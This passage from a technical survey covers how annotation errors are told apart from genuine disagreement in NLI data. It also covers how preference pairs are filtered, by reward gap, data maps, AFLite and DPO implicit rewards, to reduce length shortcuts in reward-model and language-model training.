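Some examples have more than one defensible label, since people can reasonably read an NLI pair differently or prefer different responses in a preference pair. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate this variation from real errors. Four annotators labeled 500 MultiNLI pairs, choosing one or more labels for each pair and explaining each choice. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. A label counted as an error if every annotator who had given it now rejected their own explanation for it.

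In one pair, the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" in the premise and is as much as $5 in the hypothesis. One annotator labelled this a contradiction but later rejected the explanation for that label, because a lowest price does not rule out a higher one. Two of the other annotators still accepted the explanation.

The 500 pairs had 878 labels, counting each different label once per pair. By this test, 129 of them (15%) were errors. The remaining labels averaged 1.5 per pair. Much of the disagreement therefore remained after the annotators reconsidered their labels. These pairs are not typical of MultiNLI, because they came from a collection selected for disagreement.

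Weber-Genzel and colleagues then used several methods to rank the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) later added a method in which language models write explanations for each label and then judge them. The table gives the share of real errors among each method's 100 most suspicious labels.

| Method | Errors in the top 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Random order | 14.7% |
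| Data map, variability | 22.7% |
| Data map, confidence | 23.7% |
| EVADE, best of twelve setups | 31% |
| Label counts from 100 crowd workers | 35% |
| GPT-4, judging the annotators' explanations | 46% |
| Other annotators' judgments of the explanations | 47% |

Confidence separated flipped WinoGrande labels perfectly, but here it is not much better than chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to data maps, because the small model behind them was trained on only these 500 pairs and was not given the explanations. Confidence still helped when combined with human judgments. Ranking labels by how many of the four annotators chose them gave an average precision, a measure of the whole ranking, of 40.8%. Using confidence to break ties raised it to 50.4%, the best result of any method.

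Roughly half of the 100 labels that the methods based on training dynamics ranked as most suspicious were in fact valid, for pairs that had more than one valid label. Deleting those labels would make people seem more certain about these pairs than they are.

Zuo and colleagues tested how removing errors affects a model that predicts how 100 crowd workers would divide among the three labels. Removing the errors that annotators had found in their own work made the predictions worse. For RoBERTa, the KL divergence from the crowd's answers rose from 0.167 to 0.247. Removing the errors that language models had found raised the F1 score for identifying plausible labels in all 24 comparisons, but it also increased the divergence in 23 of them.

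Phang and colleagues suggest keeping low-agreement examples, collecting more labels for them, and training and testing models on the full distribution of answers. This would preserve reasonable disagreement, but it costs more than deleting examples. Extra labels alone are also not enough to identify errors. In the ranking test, the judgments of three trained annotators who had read the explanations were more useful for finding errors than counts from 100 crowd workers.

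## First attempts to filter preference pairs for reward models

People also often disagree about which of two responses is better. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers, compared with 50% for guessing. A filter that keeps hard preference pairs may therefore keep many unreliable labels.

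### A data map of reward gaps

A data map for preference pairs can track the reward gap instead of a label's probability. Each pair's coordinates are then the mean and standard deviation of its gap across epochs.

A large positive mean gap marks an easy pair. A mean near zero with little spread means that the model never learned to separate the two responses, and a large negative mean means that it scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. Singhal and colleagues call the mean gap "confidence", so their low-confidence pairs are those near zero. On the maps of Swayamdipta and colleagues, low confidence instead means that the model contradicts the label, which corresponds to a large negative gap.

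The gap has no upper or lower limit, so the bound that gives ordinary data maps their bell shape does not apply, and a single epoch can dominate the mean. Suppose one pair has gaps of −1, −1, −1 and 7 over four epochs, and another has a gap of 0.5 in all four. The first pair has the higher mean gap (1.0 against 0.5), but the second ranks higher if we convert each gap to a probability before averaging (0.62 against 0.45). Late epochs may also have more influence on the mean, since Wang and colleagues found that reward scores kept growing during long training runs without separating chosen from rejected responses any better.

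A bigger obstacle is that developers usually train reward models for only one epoch. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark paper, describes this as common practice but cites several recent projects that got strong results with two or more. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on Cohere's language model, found that reward models memorise so much that their performance collapses in a second epoch on the same data. A map made over several epochs may therefore describe a kind of training that developers avoid. Singhal and colleagues trained for five epochs to make their maps and left out the first, which they considered noisy. They saw no significant fall in evaluation accuracy over the five epochs, but they trained the reward models they used for only one or two.

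### AFLite on pairs of responses

AFLite needs one list of numbers per example, and a preference pair has two responses. The natural choice is to subtract one response's embedding from the other's. If a reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding $h$, with weights $w$, then the reward gap of pair $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = w \cdot h(x_i, y_i^+) - w \cdot h(x_i, y_i^-) = w \cdot \left[h(x_i, y_i^+) - h(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

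A linear classifier on the difference is therefore a small reward model. The rest of the algorithm could stay the same. Researchers would train a warm-up reward model on a tenth of the pairs, discard those pairs, freeze the model and run the usual rounds. A pair's predictability score would be the share of its held-out predictions in which the chosen response scores higher.

If the chosen response always came first in the subtraction, a classifier with a constant term could learn to answer "first" every time, so researchers would have to leave out the constant or swap the order at random. Some datasets also have several responses per prompt, and the same response can appear in more than one pair. All pairs with the same prompt should then go on the same side of each split, so that a classifier isn't tested on responses it saw in training.

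Nobody seems to have published a run of AFLite on preference pairs for training a reward model. The nearest published work is the comparison by Namjoo and colleagues on TruthfulQA, whose items are also pairs of answers, but they were cleaning a benchmark. Their own method, Audit-Prune, shows how a filter can use the pair structure. For each surface feature $f$, such as the number of negations, it measures the difference $\Delta z_{i,f}$ between the true and false answers of pair $i$, and the average difference $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ across the dataset. Each pair then gets the score

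$$b_i = \sum_{f:\; \Delta z_{i,f}\,\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|$$

where $\beta_f$ is the weight that a linear classifier gives to the feature. A pair scores highly if its answers differ in the same direction as the rest of the dataset, on features that the classifier relies on. Audit-Prune deletes the highest-scoring pair, refits everything and repeats until the classifier's AUC is at or below a chosen limit, such as 0.53. It then puts back any deleted pair that does not push the AUC over the limit again. The same procedure could run on preference data with response length as one of the features, but whether a reward model would learn well from the remaining pairs is a separate question.

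### What the maps showed about length

Singhal and colleagues published the first detailed study of this kind in 2023. They trained reward models based on LLaMA-7B, an early open language model from Meta, on three datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of the preference | Accuracy of always choosing the longer response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 19,600 | Human judgments of answers to open-ended questions | 55.7% |
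| Stack | 100,000 | Upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange | 59.6% |
| RLCD | 40,000 | Responses generated with prompts for better or worse output | 63.1% |

On all three maps, most pairs had a mean gap near zero and a small spread, so the models made little progress on most of their training data. WebGPT's map was the most tightly centred. On the Stack and RLCD maps, pairs with more spread tended to have positive gaps, which suggests that the models learned something useful from them.

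Singhal and colleagues then grouped the pairs by mean gap and found that the share in which the longer response was chosen rose steadily with the gap. In the pairs that the model got confidently right, the chosen response was nearly always the longer one. In most of the pairs it got confidently wrong, the model had scored the longer response higher. Picking the longer response is only slightly better than guessing on WebGPT as a whole, but this rule accounts for most of the model's strong predictions.

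The pairs the model gets confidently wrong are more informative. A model that recognised good answers would also favour long responses if they were usually better, but it should not make so many confident mistakes in favour of the longer response. But some of these apparent mistakes may come from wrong labels. A short answer can collect more upvotes because it was posted first, and preferring the longer one would then be reasonable.

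Besides length, a reward model can use other partial information, such as the beginning of a response. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut off the end of every response in three preference datasets and trained small reward models on what remained. With one dataset, the models' accuracy on the original RewardBench was 75.9% after training on full responses, 75.9% with the first half of each, 76.4% with the first 40% and 69.9% with the first quarter. This is a little like the hypothesis-only test, but it is weaker evidence of a shortcut because the opening sentence can legitimately settle a comparison, for instance when one response refuses a dangerous request and the other complies. Cutting the same share from both responses would also leave the longer one longer, so the models could still use length.

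### Three changes to the preference data

Since the easy pairs seemed to be teaching length, Singhal and colleagues tried to weaken the shortcut by changing the training data in three ways:

- **Confidence-based truncation.** They kept half of the pairs, those in the middle of the map with mean gaps near zero, and trained a new reward model on them. (No pair can satisfy both of the printed threshold conditions, but the text describes keeping a central subset.)
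- **Length balancing.** They grouped pairs by the difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, and deleted pairs at random until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of difference.
- **Random pairing.** They added 25% more pairs, each made from a prompt's rejected response and a chosen response to some other prompt. The rejected response now counts as the better one, because it at least addresses the prompt.

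The next table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, followed by the correlation between reward and length among eight responses to the same prompt.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Truncated | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Length-balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
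| With random pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Truncation lowered accuracy on all three datasets. It substantially reduced the correlation only on Stack, where the new model was no more accurate than the length rule. The experiment did not compare truncation with keeping a random half of the data, so the loss of accuracy could come from having less data, losing the easy pairs, or both. The held-out pairs have the same length imbalance as the training data, so a model that stopped relying on length would lose some accuracy even if it judged quality equally well.

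The small effect on the correlation makes sense because truncation deletes both the confidently right pairs, in which the longer response usually won, and the confidently wrong ones, which are the best counterexamples to the length rule. Suppose that the longer response wins in 6,310 of 10,000 pairs, the same rate as in RLCD (the other numbers here are invented). Truncation removes 3,500 pairs from the top of the map, where the longer response wins 90% of the time, and 1,500 from the bottom, where it wins 10% of the time. That takes out 3,300 of the pairs that the longer response won and leaves 3,010 among the remaining 5,000, so its share of wins falls only from 63% to 60%. A filter can therefore remove half of a dataset and leave the shortcut almost intact.

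Singhal and colleagues also tried keeping other parts of the map and report no notable differences in the results. After they cut out the middle and trained on the rest, the new map had much the same shape as the old one. When they removed only the easy pairs from RLCD, most of the remaining pairs moved towards zero gap and low spread, as on the WebGPT map. This resembles the failure on small ambiguous subsets of WinoGrande, where the model also learned much less from the remaining examples without the easy ones.

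Balancing affected the three datasets very differently. On WebGPT it can keep up to 89% of the pairs, yet accuracy fell almost to chance, so the reward model had probably learned little apart from length. On Stack it removed the correlation with length and left accuracy 12 points above chance, so the model could learn something besides length. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, so unequal numbers of longer and shorter winners cannot be the main reason that the RLCD model favours length.

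Random pairing was the only change that reduced the correlation on every dataset without lowering accuracy. Singhal and colleagues designed it to make the model rely on the prompt instead of style. It may also have reduced the length bias directly, because rejected responses tend to be shorter than chosen ones, and in the added pairs a rejected response is always labeled as the preferred one.

### The effect on the language model

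A reward model matters mainly for its effect on the language model trained with it. Singhal and colleagues used each reward model in reinforcement learning, then had a panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compare the resulting language models on 500 prompts. The table shows how often each language model beat the one trained with the standard reward model, so 50% means the two were equally good. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from 50%.

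| Reward model's training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 42%* | 42%* | 37%* |
| Truncated | 44%* | 44%* | 50% |
| Length-balanced | Not tested | 57%* | 44%* |
| With random pairing | 49% | 58%* | 44%* |

On WebGPT and Stack, truncating the data removed most of the benefit of reinforcement learning, leaving results only two points better than without reinforcement learning. Truncation did no harm on RLCD. The clearest improvements came from balancing and random pairing on Stack. Singhal and colleagues did not test the balanced WebGPT data because its reward model was barely better than chance.

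Reward models with a weaker correlation with length did not reliably lead to shorter responses. On RLCD, the starting model wrote 59 tokens on average, and standard reinforcement learning raised this to 94. Balancing gave 82 tokens, truncation 97 and random pairing 112, although the random-pairing reward model had the weakest correlation with length of the four. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever raises the score, so a moderate preference for length in the reward model may be enough to make responses longer.

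The simulated annotators may favour length too. As a test, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula based only on how close a response was to a target length. The resulting language models beat the starting models 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets. They also nearly matched standard training on WebGPT and RLCD, winning 48% of comparisons on each. Longer responses may be more informative, or the annotators may just like them. Either way, win rates from these annotators cannot show whether a change to the data helped the reward model learn anything beyond length.

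These results come from 7-billion-parameter models with little ability to judge content, so they are mainly of historical interest. Several newer reward models even penalise wordy answers.

### How removing easy pairs can reverse a shortcut

In the same 10,000 pairs, the longer response wins 6,310 times. The simplest way to remove the easy pairs is to delete every pair that the length rule gets right. This leaves 3,690 pairs, and the shorter response wins in all of them. Length was only a weak shortcut before, but it now predicts the winner perfectly, so a reward model trained on these pairs would learn to prefer short responses. Balancing deletes only the surplus of 2,620 pairs in which the longer response wins. It keeps 7,380 pairs, or somewhat fewer when it also has to match the size of the length differences.

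AFLite limits such reversals by removing pairs in batches and retraining its classifiers between them. Suppose the classifiers can use only length as a cue and each trains on 1,000 pairs, while AFLite removes up to 500 pairs per round with a threshold of 0.75. In the first round, the classifiers learn that longer responses win, so the 6,310 pairs in which the longer response won get scores near 1 and the other 3,690 get scores near 0. AFLite removes 500 of the 6,310 and retrains the classifiers on the remaining data.

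After five rounds, the longer response wins in 3,810 pairs and the shorter one in 3,690. The imbalance is now so small that only about 70% of random samples of 1,000 pairs contain more longer winners than shorter ones, and so only about 70% of the classifiers learn that longer is better. The 3,810 pairs score around 0.70, which is below the threshold, so filtering probably stops.

| Procedure | Longer wins | Shorter wins | Pairs kept |
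| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filtering | 6,310 | 3,690 | 10,000 |
| Delete every pair the rule solves | 0 | 3,690 | 3,690 |
| Balance by random deletion | 3,690 | 3,690 | 7,380 |
| AFLite, five rounds | 3,810 | 3,690 | 7,500 |

If the scores happened to reach 0.75 anyway, AFLite would delete another 500 pairs, leaving 3,310 in which the longer response wins and 3,690 in which the shorter one does. Most classifiers would then learn that shorter responses win, and the next batch deleted would come from the pairs that fit that pattern. Retraining therefore corrects an overshoot, and the threshold ends the process. This protection depends on the settings, because with 5,000 training pairs each, the classifiers would detect much smaller imbalances, and AFLite could keep deleting from alternate sides until it reached its minimum size.

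Some procedures called AFLite lack this protection. The version Fang and colleagues describe trains 20 classifiers, then deletes every example scoring above 0.8, without a batch limit or further rounds. In the length example, it would delete all 6,310 pairs at once. This may be one reason it did so poorly on their event-ordering task.

Real embeddings contain many cues, so the outcome would be less clear-cut. The highest-scoring pairs would tend to be ones where length and quality favor the same response, so removing them would leave a larger share of pairs where the two conflict. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs might learn to distinguish length from quality, or it might have too little signal to learn either.

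*DynaCF* (2026) down-weights some preference pairs instead of deleting them. It rewrites the chosen response to change superficial features while keeping the meaning, then measures how much the current reward model's score gap between the chosen and rejected responses changes. Pairs whose gap changes a lot or reverses sign get less weight in the loss at that step. Because the weight depends on the model's sensitivity to superficial features, an easy pair can keep its full weight if the model isn't relying on those features.

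### Maps from several reward models

Wang and colleagues made a second kind of map. They trained ten reward models, based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model saw the pairs in a different random order. For each pair, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the reward gap, which they called preference strength, across the ten models. This kind of map takes ten training runs, but each run needs only one epoch, which is usual for reward models.

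These are three of their examples:

- **Strongly negative (mean −5.86, spread 0.75):** A user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one." and the rejected one describes several strategies.
- **Near zero (mean 0.003, spread 0.22):** A user wants help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind.
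- **Strongly positive (mean 9.16, spread 0.99):** A user asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies.

About a quarter of the pairs had a negative mean, even though all ten models had trained on them. The spread between models was smallest in the middle of the range of means and rose towards both ends. Wang and colleagues suggest that models agree less on large errors and very strong preferences. Differences in scale may explain part of the pattern, because a model with a wider range of scores gives larger gaps at both ends. In the first and third examples, the spread is 13% and 11% of the size of the mean, about what differences in scale would produce.

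Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by mean gap, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group alone to find out what each part of the map contributes.

| Share of pairs, from lowest mean gap | Accuracy on the validation set | Interpretation by Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–20% | Worse than guessing | Mostly wrong labels |
| 20–40% | About 50% | Almost no difference between the responses |
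| 40–90% | Good | Normal preferences |
| 90–100% | Good, but not the best | Strong preferences, possibly with simple patterns |

GPT-4's judgments fit this interpretation. On the validation set, it agreed with the recorded label for 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest mean gap, 54.4% of those with a mean gap near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each. It gave the same answer every time for more than half of the pairs in the 20% with the largest gaps, but for less than 40% of those in the 20% with the smallest. They used a single reward model and ignored the sign of the gap, so their smallest gaps correspond to the middle of the ensemble map.

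For the bottom 20% of pairs, Wang and colleagues got better results by swapping the chosen and rejected responses than by using the original labels. This is some evidence that the labels were wrong, but the reasoning is partly circular. The models gave these pairs negative gaps because their labels contradicted the pattern in the rest of the data. Training on these pairs alone would teach the opposite pattern, and swapping their labels would restore the original one, even if it were a shortcut.

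Singhal and colleagues had interpreted the same region differently, as pairs the model got wrong because it followed the length rule. Both interpretations can be right, for different datasets or for different pairs in the same dataset. If the 1,500 negative pairs in the truncation example have correct labels, swapping all of them raises the share of longer winners from 63% to 75% and strengthens the shortcut. It is therefore important to check the labels with a judge outside the ensemble. GPT-4 does this reasonably well, although it may share some of the models' preferences, including one for longer answers.

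At the other end, the strongest 10% of pairs were easy to overfit. The training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the validation loss rose, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the model was learning surface patterns. They did not delete these pairs. They used soft labels, which treat the chosen response as the better one with probability $1-\alpha$ instead of 1:

$$L = -(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} - \alpha\log\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

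A larger gap always lowers the loss with ordinary labels, but with soft labels the loss is lowest at $\Delta = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, about 2.2 for $\alpha = 0.1$, so training does not push the gap beyond that. Soft labels clearly improved accuracy for this group. They worked better still with a margin, a term based on the ensemble's mean gap that pushes the scores further apart when the preference is strong.

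Wang and colleagues then trained on the full dataset with different combinations of swapped labels, soft labels and margins. Models with uncorrected labels did best on the original validation set, but its labels have the same kinds of errors as the training labels. On validation pairs relabelled by GPT-4, the accuracy of these models fluctuated widely during training, while models with corrected or softened labels were stable. In reinforcement learning, the resulting language models improved clearly on harmful prompts and less on ordinary requests for help.

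*Command A* describes a similar use of ensembles in a commercial system. The reward model trains first on about 4 million lower-quality samples relabelled by an ensemble of reward models, and then on about 350,000 higher-quality samples. If the ensemble's label for a sample contradicts the human annotation, the developers move the sample to the first stage instead of discarding it. Verified ties get a soft label of 0.5.

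A map of gaps doesn't show how good the two responses are. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, therefore plot the average score of the responses to a prompt against the variance of those scores. With two responses, the variance is $(\Delta/2)^2$, so ranking pairs by variance is the same as ranking them by the size of the gap. They split the map into a third with high variance, a third with low variance and a high average score, and a third with low variance and a low average score.

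They used each third to train language models directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model. For one language model and training method, the low-variance, high-quality third of UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, gave a win rate of 25.2% on a standard test of chat responses, compared with 17.5% for the full dataset and 4.2% for the high-variance third. With a different training method, the high-quality third did about as well as the full dataset (17.7% against 18.2%). On a smaller-scale test with human-labelled pairs, every subset scored between 4.2% and 5.0%, so the advantage depends on both the data and the training method.

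## Why studies disagree about easy and hard preference pairs

Since 2025, several groups have ranked preference pairs by reward gap and trained on only one end of the ranking. Some got better models from the pairs with the smallest gaps and others from the pairs with the largest, even when using the same dataset in a few cases. Most of this work uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO also provides a way to measure the gap with little extra computation.

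### The implicit reward

DPO starts with two copies of a language model that can already follow instructions. One copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed. The other, $\pi_\theta$, trains to make chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones. The change in a response's probability then serves as its score, called the implicit reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}$$

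Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. DPO's loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with this score replacing the reward model's score. Anyone with a preference-trained model and its reference can therefore compute a pair's gap with four prediction passes, one for each combination of model and response.

The implicit reward measures how training changed a response's probability, so it is only an indirect measure of quality. It is also a sum over tokens, so its size depends on the response's length. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 200-token response scores about 0.4 if training made each token 2% more probable, and a 400-token response scores about 0.8 for the same change. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that implicit reward models rely more on superficial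 token-level cues than ordinary reward models do, and tend to generalise worse. A filter that uses implicit rewards could inherit this weakness.

### Training on the smallest gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, make the case for hard pairs. They scored four preference datasets with an existing DPO model and kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps in each. They then trained reward models with 2 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. These are the results for the Skywork dataset, which has 77,000 pairs:

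| RewardBench category | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest gaps, 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 86.0% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Chat-Hard | 68.9% | 64.3% | 77.9% |
| Safety | 80.1% | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| Reasoning | 83.5% | 63.4% | 61.4% |
| Total | 78.1% | 71.9% | 75.9% |

Compared with training on all pairs, training on the smallest-gap subset raises the Chat-Hard score by 9 points and lowers the Reasoning score by 22. Training on the random subset also lowers the Reasoning score, by 20 points, so nearly all of that loss comes from having less data. The Chat-Hard gain comes from the selection, since training on the random subset gives a lower Chat-Hard score than training on the full dataset.

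On the other three datasets, the smallest-gap subset also had a higher total than the random one, by 1.3 to 3.1 points. It beat the full dataset only on SHP, a set of 385,000 human preferences, and by just half a point. (The paper's text puts the share of cases in which the subset beats the full data at over 67.5%, but its table of reward-model results gives 11 of 20.)

Qi and colleagues argue that models learn more from pairs with smaller gaps because those pairs produce larger gradients. Their argument covers only gaps of zero or more, and they call negative gaps undesirable. But they rank pairs by the signed gap, so their subset starts with the pairs in which the scoring model rates the rejected response furthest above the chosen one. If at least a tenth of a dataset has negative gaps, the subset contains only pairs with negative gaps.

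A reward model failed when Wang and colleagues trained it on the bottom fifth of their ensemble map, but one trained on such pairs may not. Their ensemble had trained on the pairs it scored. The scoring model here had not, and some of its disagreements with the labels may be its own errors.

The subset fails when it gets small enough. On SHP, the total was 70.6% with the 10% of pairs that had the lowest gaps, and 62.8% with the lowest 5%. Too little data is probably not the cause, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and 6,100 pairs from UltraFeedback were enough for 73.3%. Wrong labels are probably most common among the pairs with the most negative gaps. The drop resembles the result on WinoGrande, where small subsets of ambiguous questions were useless for training.

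### Training on the largest gaps

Lin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on HH-RLHF. They trained an initial reward model on the pairs, ranked them by absolute reward gap, and trained a new reward model on the top of the ranking. They then used the new model for reinforcement learning and had GPT-4 compare the resulting language model's responses with the chosen responses in the test set. The last row of the table shows results for DPO, where the gaps come from implicit rewards. The percentages in brackets are the shares of pairs kept, which they picked because they gave the best results.

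| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

Picking the best of several subset sizes inflates the results for both kinds of subset, but the largest-gap subsets still score 6 to 11 points higher than the random ones. When Lin and colleagues chose the pairs with the smallest gaps instead, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%.

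Their theoretical argument is weaker than these results. Training treats each label as certain, although people would choose the preferred response only with some probability $p$. For a single pair with gap $\Delta$, this changes the loss by $(1-p)\Delta$. If the gap matches the true preference, this error is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.07 at a gap of 4, but zero at a gap of 0. This pattern doesn't show in their formula for the average error, which treats $p$ and the gap as independent. So the argument supports choosing large gaps over moderate ones, but not avoiding pairs with almost no gap.

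Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, kept only the top 10% of UltraFeedback. They combined implicit gaps with gaps from an ordinary reward model by turning each gap $i$ into a probability $p_i$ that the label is right, then computing

$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to give 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5, so a pair needs support from both sources to rank highly. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models trained on the selected tenth had win rates 3 to 8 points higher than when trained on the full dataset. These win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge responses to 805 prompts.

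Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, tried to isolate the effect of difficulty by treating a reward model as an oracle whose scores are correct. They compared easy and hard pairs in reward-model training, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Easy pairs consistently gave better results, even when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the training compute.

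### Leaving out the hardest pairs

A more moderate option is to drop only the pairs that are too hard for the model. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, first checked that difficulty is stable enough to measure. They recorded when a model learned each of 300 test pairs, defined as the training step after which the implicit gap stayed above 0.4. The order in which pairs were learned was similar across 40 runs, which used four models and different samples of training data.

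Tracking every step is expensive, so they used a cheaper score for selection:

1. Split the dataset in half at random and train one model on each half with DPO.
2. Compute each model's loss on the half it did not train on.
3. Repeat with two more random splits and average each pair's three losses.
4. Train the final model on the pairs with the lowest average loss, going from easy to hard.

Like AFLite, this procedure scores only held-out examples, but it keeps the predictable ones that AFLite would remove. It also requires six runs on half the data, which together use as much compute as three full training runs, before training the final model.

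Gao and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets. In each case, performance rose while the model trained on the easier pairs and fell once it reached the hardest. Training on the easy pairs in random order gave similar results, so leaving out the hard pairs mattered more than the order. On UltraFeedback, they kept the easiest half.

### Giving hard pairs a different role

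Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, agree that hard pairs hurt DPO training, but they blame the training method. When two responses are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the chosen one. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the easier pairs and then uses only the chosen responses from the hardest pairs, as examples to imitate. This avoids the problem because imitation never pushes down a response's probability.

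MixDPO measures difficulty by the difference between a language model's quality ratings of the two responses. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, about 7,400 pairs counted as hard, and MixDPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer responses, from 9.4% to 14.4%. The result depends heavily on the cutoff. When about half of the pairs counted as hard, the win rate fell to 3.8%.

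*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence against keeping only the easiest pairs. For each instruction, a language model writes a checklist of requirements, and a judge scores two responses on every item. The paper's standard method keeps the 40% of pairs whose scores differ most on at least one item. In a side experiment, the researchers kept only the 10% with the largest differences, and performance fell sharply on FollowBench and InFoBench, two tests of following detailed instructions.

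They did not compare this with a random 10%, so the fall could come from having less data. It could also come from the kind of pair that remains. Both responses in a pair came from the same model at a setting that makes its word choice more random, and some of the published low-scoring responses are a jumble of several languages. Such a response loses by a wide margin, but the comparison teaches a model little about following detailed instructions.

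### Different definitions of difficulty

The studies use "easy" and "hard" for quite different things. The last column shows what each one measured that bears on shortcuts.

| Study | How it ranks pairs | What it keeps | Evidence on shortcuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qi and colleagues | Signed implicit gap from an outside model | Lowest 10% | Comparison with selecting the longest pairs |
| Lin and colleagues | Absolute gap from a reward model trained on the same pairs | Highest 40–60% | Sycophancy and other biases, but not length |
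| Deng and colleagues | Implicit and ordinary gaps combined | Highest 10% | Length-controlled win rate |
| Wibisono and colleagues | Gap from an oracle | Highest 20% | Overall performance only |
| Gao and colleagues | Held-out DPO loss | Easiest 50% | Length-controlled win rate |
| Pang and colleagues | Difference in quality ratings | All pairs, with the hardest for imitation | Length-controlled win rate |
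| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | Difference in checklist scores | Highest 40% | None for the choice of pairs |

These definitions can classify the same pair differently. Deng and colleagues found that implicit gaps and ordinary reward gaps are only weakly correlated on UltraFeedback, and many pairs with a large positive implicit gap had a strongly negative ordinary one. The hardest tenth of pairs by one measure may therefore include many that are easy by the other. Two studies whose results seem to contradict each other may have selected overlapping data.

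Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, turn this disagreement into a selection method. They compare the model's current implicit reward gap between the two responses with the gap in ordinary rewards. The most useful pairs by this measure have a large quality difference that the model has not yet learned, so they are easy by ordinary rewards but hard by the implicit gap.

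Definitions cannot explain the whole conflict, though. The DPO loss falls steadily as the signed implicit gap rises, so Gao and colleagues rank pairs by almost the same quantity as Qi and colleagues. Gao and colleagues discard the high-loss pairs, while Qi and colleagues keep the low-gap pairs, and both report good results on UltraFeedback. The main remaining difference is which models produced the scores. Gao and colleagues trained their scoring models on the dataset itself, so a high loss means that a pair doesn't fit the other pairs. Qi and colleagues used a model with its own training history, so a low gap may only mean that the model and the dataset rank the responses differently.

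### Wrong labels

If hard pairs often have wrong labels, selecting them should help on clean data and hurt on noisy data. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In Lin and colleagues' sample of HH-RLHF pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 83% of pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, but on fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest gaps. Gao and colleagues also found that hard pairs did more harm in UltraFeedback, which has known label errors, than in a smaller, higher-quality dataset.

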